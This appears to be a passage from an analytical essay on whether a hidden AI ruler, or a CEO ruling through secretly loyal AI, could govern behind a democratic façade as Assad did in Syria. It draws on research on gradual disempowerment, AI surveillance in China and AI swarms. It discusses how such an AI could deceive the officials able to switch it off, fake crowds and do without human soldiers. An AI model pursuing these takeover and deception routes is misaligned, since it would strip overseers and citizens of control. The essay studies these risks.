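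*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how something like this could come about without anyone, human or machine, trying to seize power. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean, until elections made little difference. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the ruler is the human head of an AI company. He governs through AI systems that are secretly loyal to him, and the president becomes like a Japanese emperor under a shogun. Chinese diplomats settle everything with the CEO before the two countries' presidents shake hands at a ceremony. Members of the group put the chance of a CEO using AI to become dictator at 2 to 20 per cent, assuming that AI doesn't take over by itself. They add that an AI that was only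 using the CEO and would later turn on him would look basically the same from outside.

### The inference and its premises

Syria and late socialism suggest that a façade of this kind would not have to fool everyone. People could suspect that parliament no longer decided anything and still vote, write to their representatives and watch the debates, provided that open dissent was costly or pointless. Nobody seems to have made this argument in print. It is an inference, and it needs at least four premises:

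1. People will go through the motions of institutions they don't believe in.
2. Widely shared disbelief doesn't bring a government down unless people can act on it.
3. A hidden AI ruler could make dissent at least as costly or pointless as human dictators have.
4. It makes no important difference that the ruler is hidden.

The first premise is well supported, at least for rituals that require little of people. The second is also well supported, since Assad kept Damascus for thirteen years after millions of Syrians had openly rejected him. The third depends on technology that only partly exists, and the fourth is wrong as stated.

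### A ruler without a portrait

Syrians knew who ruled them, and the portraits and marches displayed their ruler's power. A hidden ruler can't display its own strength without revealing itself, so it either can't deter resistance this way or has to do so indirectly. A police parade may discourage people from resisting the state, whoever controls it. But people would then attribute that power to the generals and ministers, and a general whom people fear and soldiers obey is a possible rival to the hidden ruler.

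The rituals would also differ in content. Assad's cult exaggerated the gifts of a man who really was in charge, whereas citizens under a hidden AI would act "as if" they governed themselves. Havel's Czechoslovakia is a closer match, because the regime there officially claimed that the workers ruled. Communist Poland may be closer still. Its own institutions governed in name, while Poles assumed that the Soviet army decided how far anything could change. That arrangement lasted for decades although it deceived hardly anyone. But the Soviet army was not hidden either, and knowing its strength kept Poles from acting.

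### Real secrets and open secrets

If the AI's rule is a real secret, and the generals, judges and members of parliament in the scenario can still switch the system off, it has to deceive them about who rules. They must believe that they are in charge, or at least that the system is only advising them. A single disclosure could end the system's rule if enough of them believed it. Wedeen's Syria is no guide here, because the Syrian regime never had to hide that Assad ruled.

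An open secret can last as long as nobody can act on it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the CEO's rule starts as a real secret and becomes an open one. The president mishandles a crisis and the CEO solves it. Congress passes a disastrous law, then backs down when he urges it to. His dominance "becomes a joke, then a meme, then a fait accompli". By the time people are joking about it, they are in much the same position as Syrians laughing at their president's titles. The comparison with Syria starts to be useful at that point, but it can't explain how the CEO got that far.

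One reader of the scenario guessed that it is hard to shift the balance of power very far without the people who are losing noticing that something is wrong. The scenario's author replied, tentatively, that an AI with the skill of the best human politicians would have a good chance of doing so unnoticed if it also knew what everyone involved wanted and could coordinate its influence over them all. Neither had much evidence. The reader's objection is strong for the early stage, because politicians who lose influence tend to look for someone to blame, and they can still do something about it then.

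There could be a long period of private suspicion between the two kinds of secret. Suppose that 60 of the 100 members of a parliament suspect that the system is making their decisions, but each thinks that only a handful of others do. Nobody raises it, because each expects to look like a crank. The secret is then safe even though most members have guessed it. This is pluralistic ignorance, and it is more fragile than the Syrian kind of pretence, because a single frank conversation between members could begin to end it, whereas Syrians had such conversations for years and still went on marching.

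### Costly dissent and pointless dissent

Dissent is dangerous when somebody will punish it and pointless when no institution is left that could respond to it. These two conditions work quite differently, but the inference treats them as interchangeable.

Take a citizen who gains 10 if a protest succeeds. Suppose first that protest is costly. It has an even chance of success, but she loses 15 if it fails, so it is worth

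0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5

and she stays at home. Now suppose instead that protest is perfectly legal but can't change anything. She would lose only an afternoon, worth 0.5, but she would gain nothing, so protesting is worth −0.5 and she stays at home again.

Then a million people decide to join her. In the first case, the police might now punish only one protester in a hundred, so her expected loss from failure falls from 15 to 0.15 and protesting is worth about 4.9. In the second case, protesting is still worth −0.5, because a large crowd protects its members from punishment but doesn't create a court or ministry able to act on what they want. Almost everything in Kuran's account of surprising revolutions, including the tipping points, concerns dissent that risks punishment.

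A ruler that could count on dissent having no effect would not need anyone to pretend. It could let people publish whatever they liked about the system under their own names, and the result would look more like a free country than like Syria. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which oversight boards survive but can review the system's decisions only with the help of more AI. A citizen could complain to such a board and get a polite, well-argued answer, but the board would still depend on AI to assess the complaint.

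Still, people have to think that dissent is pointless, and they can be wrong, as Poles were after Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. If a hidden ruler depended even slightly on human cooperation, it would need people to keep believing that it didn't. It therefore couldn't be indifferent to what they thought of its power, even if it didn't need them to think it was good or had a right to rule.

### What surveillance has been shown to do

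The security officer could control a Syrian town with his notebook, but he could sit in only one café at a time, and people went on joking elsewhere. AI removes much of that limit. The 2026 paper *From Democracies to Autocracies* argues that AI sharply reduces the money and labour needed for mass surveillance under any kind of government. Police departments in the United States have also used AI to predict crime.

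The best measurements come from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with records of what the police in each area had bought. Police forces bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest. This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, because the places with the most of it also have the most unrest. The study therefore used the weather, which affects whether people come out to protest but not how much AI the police already own. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, weather that usually brings unrest had about a quarter less effect. Where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference, which suggests that the police's use of it mattered and not just a modern local government.

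The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, since the data fit anything from almost no effect to about a half. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think China owes its stability mainly to AI. Facial recognition catches people who have already gone into the street, so the study is evidence about public dissent.

The evidence on private dissent is thinner. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese government is developing language models to monitor opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, across text, video and audio, and has begun testing some of them. The state is funding this work because commercial models are not good enough in these languages and companies have little reason to improve them. This shows what the government wants to be able to do, but not that the models can identify a disloyal person or have made anyone more obedient.

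Surveillance that detected private complaints might have a large effect. In Kuran's society of ten, nine people ended up protesting after the police insulted one woman's brother. A government that heard her complaining at home could detain her before she protested. That would leave one protester among the nine people still free, or 11 per cent. Nobody else joins until at least 20 per cent are protesting, so the one arrest would prevent an uprising. No past secret police could have known which of the ten to arrest, because the woman may not have known her own threshold.

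People who know that something is listening in their kitchens will stop complaining there, and the government will learn less. Some Syrians kept whispering for months after they left the country, and a machine listening to people that cautious would have learned very little. A hidden ruler might learn more than Assad did, as long as people thought that nobody was listening. But it would lose that advantage as it acted on what it heard, because if the police detain a woman for a remark she made at home, she can work out that someone heard it.

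### Crowds that aren't there

The regime had to bring real people to a rally in Damascus. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) is about crowds that need no people. It describes a "swarm" as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to how people respond. Such accounts could join many separate online communities and give each the impression that most people elsewhere agree about something. People then adjust their own views to what seems normal.

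The obvious use of a false crowd to a hidden ruler would be to make objectors think they were few. That could keep them at home even if they never changed their minds about the government. But the false crowd would have none of the other effects Wedeen attributes to the real one, because being outnumbered by software doesn't make people practise obedience or become complicit.

Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional, and so far there is little sign of them at scale. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, still describes the full capabilities of swarms in October 2026 as "emerging rather than entrenched". Older campaigns, which relied on human workers, suggest that opinion is hard to manufacture. In Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and researchers could detect no effect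 on opinions or turnout. In the Russian surveys on Putin's popularity, telling people that he was popular had no effect on their support, but telling them that he was unpopular reduced it. If that result holds more widely, hiding real objections would help a ruler more than faking support.

False crowds could help with that too, even after people discovered them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some manipulators may welcome exposure, because people who know that many accounts are fake start to doubt the real ones. A hundred thousand sincere complaints would then look like another swarm of fake accounts. Contradictory stories may have had a similar effect on uncommitted Syrians in 2011.

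People who no longer trust what they read can still go and see events for themselves. The marchers in Leipzig could see one another, but most East Germans learned about them from television, and people who have stopped trusting video would have to rely on friends who were there. Schroeder and colleagues also expect some people to move to smaller private groups and to news outlets that they can hold to account. Small groups make it easier to trust what others say but harder to find out how many people in the rest of the country agree. Syrians already had this problem when they told jokes in their living rooms.

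### Soldiers who don't watch their neighbours

The largest difference from Syria is that an AI ruler might not need people to carry out its orders. Assad depended on soldiers who could desert, and in 2024 they did. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of dependence has restrained every government so far. A government can't do too much harm to the families its soldiers come from, and soldiers and officials can refuse particular orders. Governments also need taxes, which gives them a reason to keep people educated and productive. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. AI could let states without oil depend less on their citizens too, for soldiers as well as revenue. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that dictators could use drones and robots to put down an uprising that human troops might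 have joined.

If that happened, a collapse like Syria's in 2024 would hardly be possible. Syrian soldiers went home when their pay fell to 20 dollars a month and ran when the units next to them ran, but machines that follow orders would do neither. Disbelief among citizens would matter even less than it did in Syria, because it could no longer spread to the armed forces.

No state is near this yet. In the Chinese areas that Beraja and colleagues studied, police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, but a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks, presumably to handle what the software found. Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of China's online censorship and deletes banned posts within seconds. Companies were still advertising for human censors because the software lacked their political judgement, although this need is expected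 to shrink. Surveillance AI is also spreading. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) find that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than mature democracies to import it, especially from China.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It argues that strong states have relied on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which machines can only simulate, so "machine loyalty" is no loyalty at all. Machines do lack the feeling of loyalty, but it isn't obvious that a ruler needs them to have it. Dictators value loyalty because it keeps people at their posts when pay and threats no longer do, and it is unnecessary in a machine that reliably stays at its post. The argument is more worrying for a human dictator if the machines are unreliable, because he would have dismissed the people who could have protected him from them.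 An AI ruler would face that problem only if it couldn't rely on other AI systems or copies of itself.

### Why keep the façade at all?

One reply to the inference is that rulers use rituals of obedience to manage people whose cooperation they need. A ruler that needs nobody's cooperation has no use for such rituals, so it has no reason to keep a parliament for people to pretend to believe in.

In a passage from "On Violence" quoted in Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Hannah Arendt writes that no government has ever rested on violence alone. Even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, by letting one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased.

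The reply is right about a ruler that has become fully independent, and this severely limits the inference. While people can still switch the system off, it must keep its rule truly hidden, and the Syrian case reveals little about how to do that. Once it needs nobody, it can stop pretending whenever it likes. The comparison with acting "as if" applies only between these stages, when the ruler is too strong for most people to challenge but still needs many of them to turn up for work. During that period it is also vulnerable to the kind of desertion that brought down Assad.

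The façade might still outlast its usefulness, because abolishing a parliament causes more trouble than keeping one. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Congress and the president may survive far into the future as harmless figureheads, or the CEO may tire of the pretense and take the title himself. In the version Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may be nobody to make that choice. Committees would keep meeting because they always had, as Komsomol committees did, and a vote could come to mean something very different without anyone changing the procedure.

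How long the middle period would last depends on how fast AI replaces people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled when AI had replaced only some people, a hidden ruler could depend for decades on engineers, police officers and clerks who had guessed what they were working for. Roughly as in Syria, their belief in it would matter little on an ordinary working day but a great deal if it needed them to take a risk.
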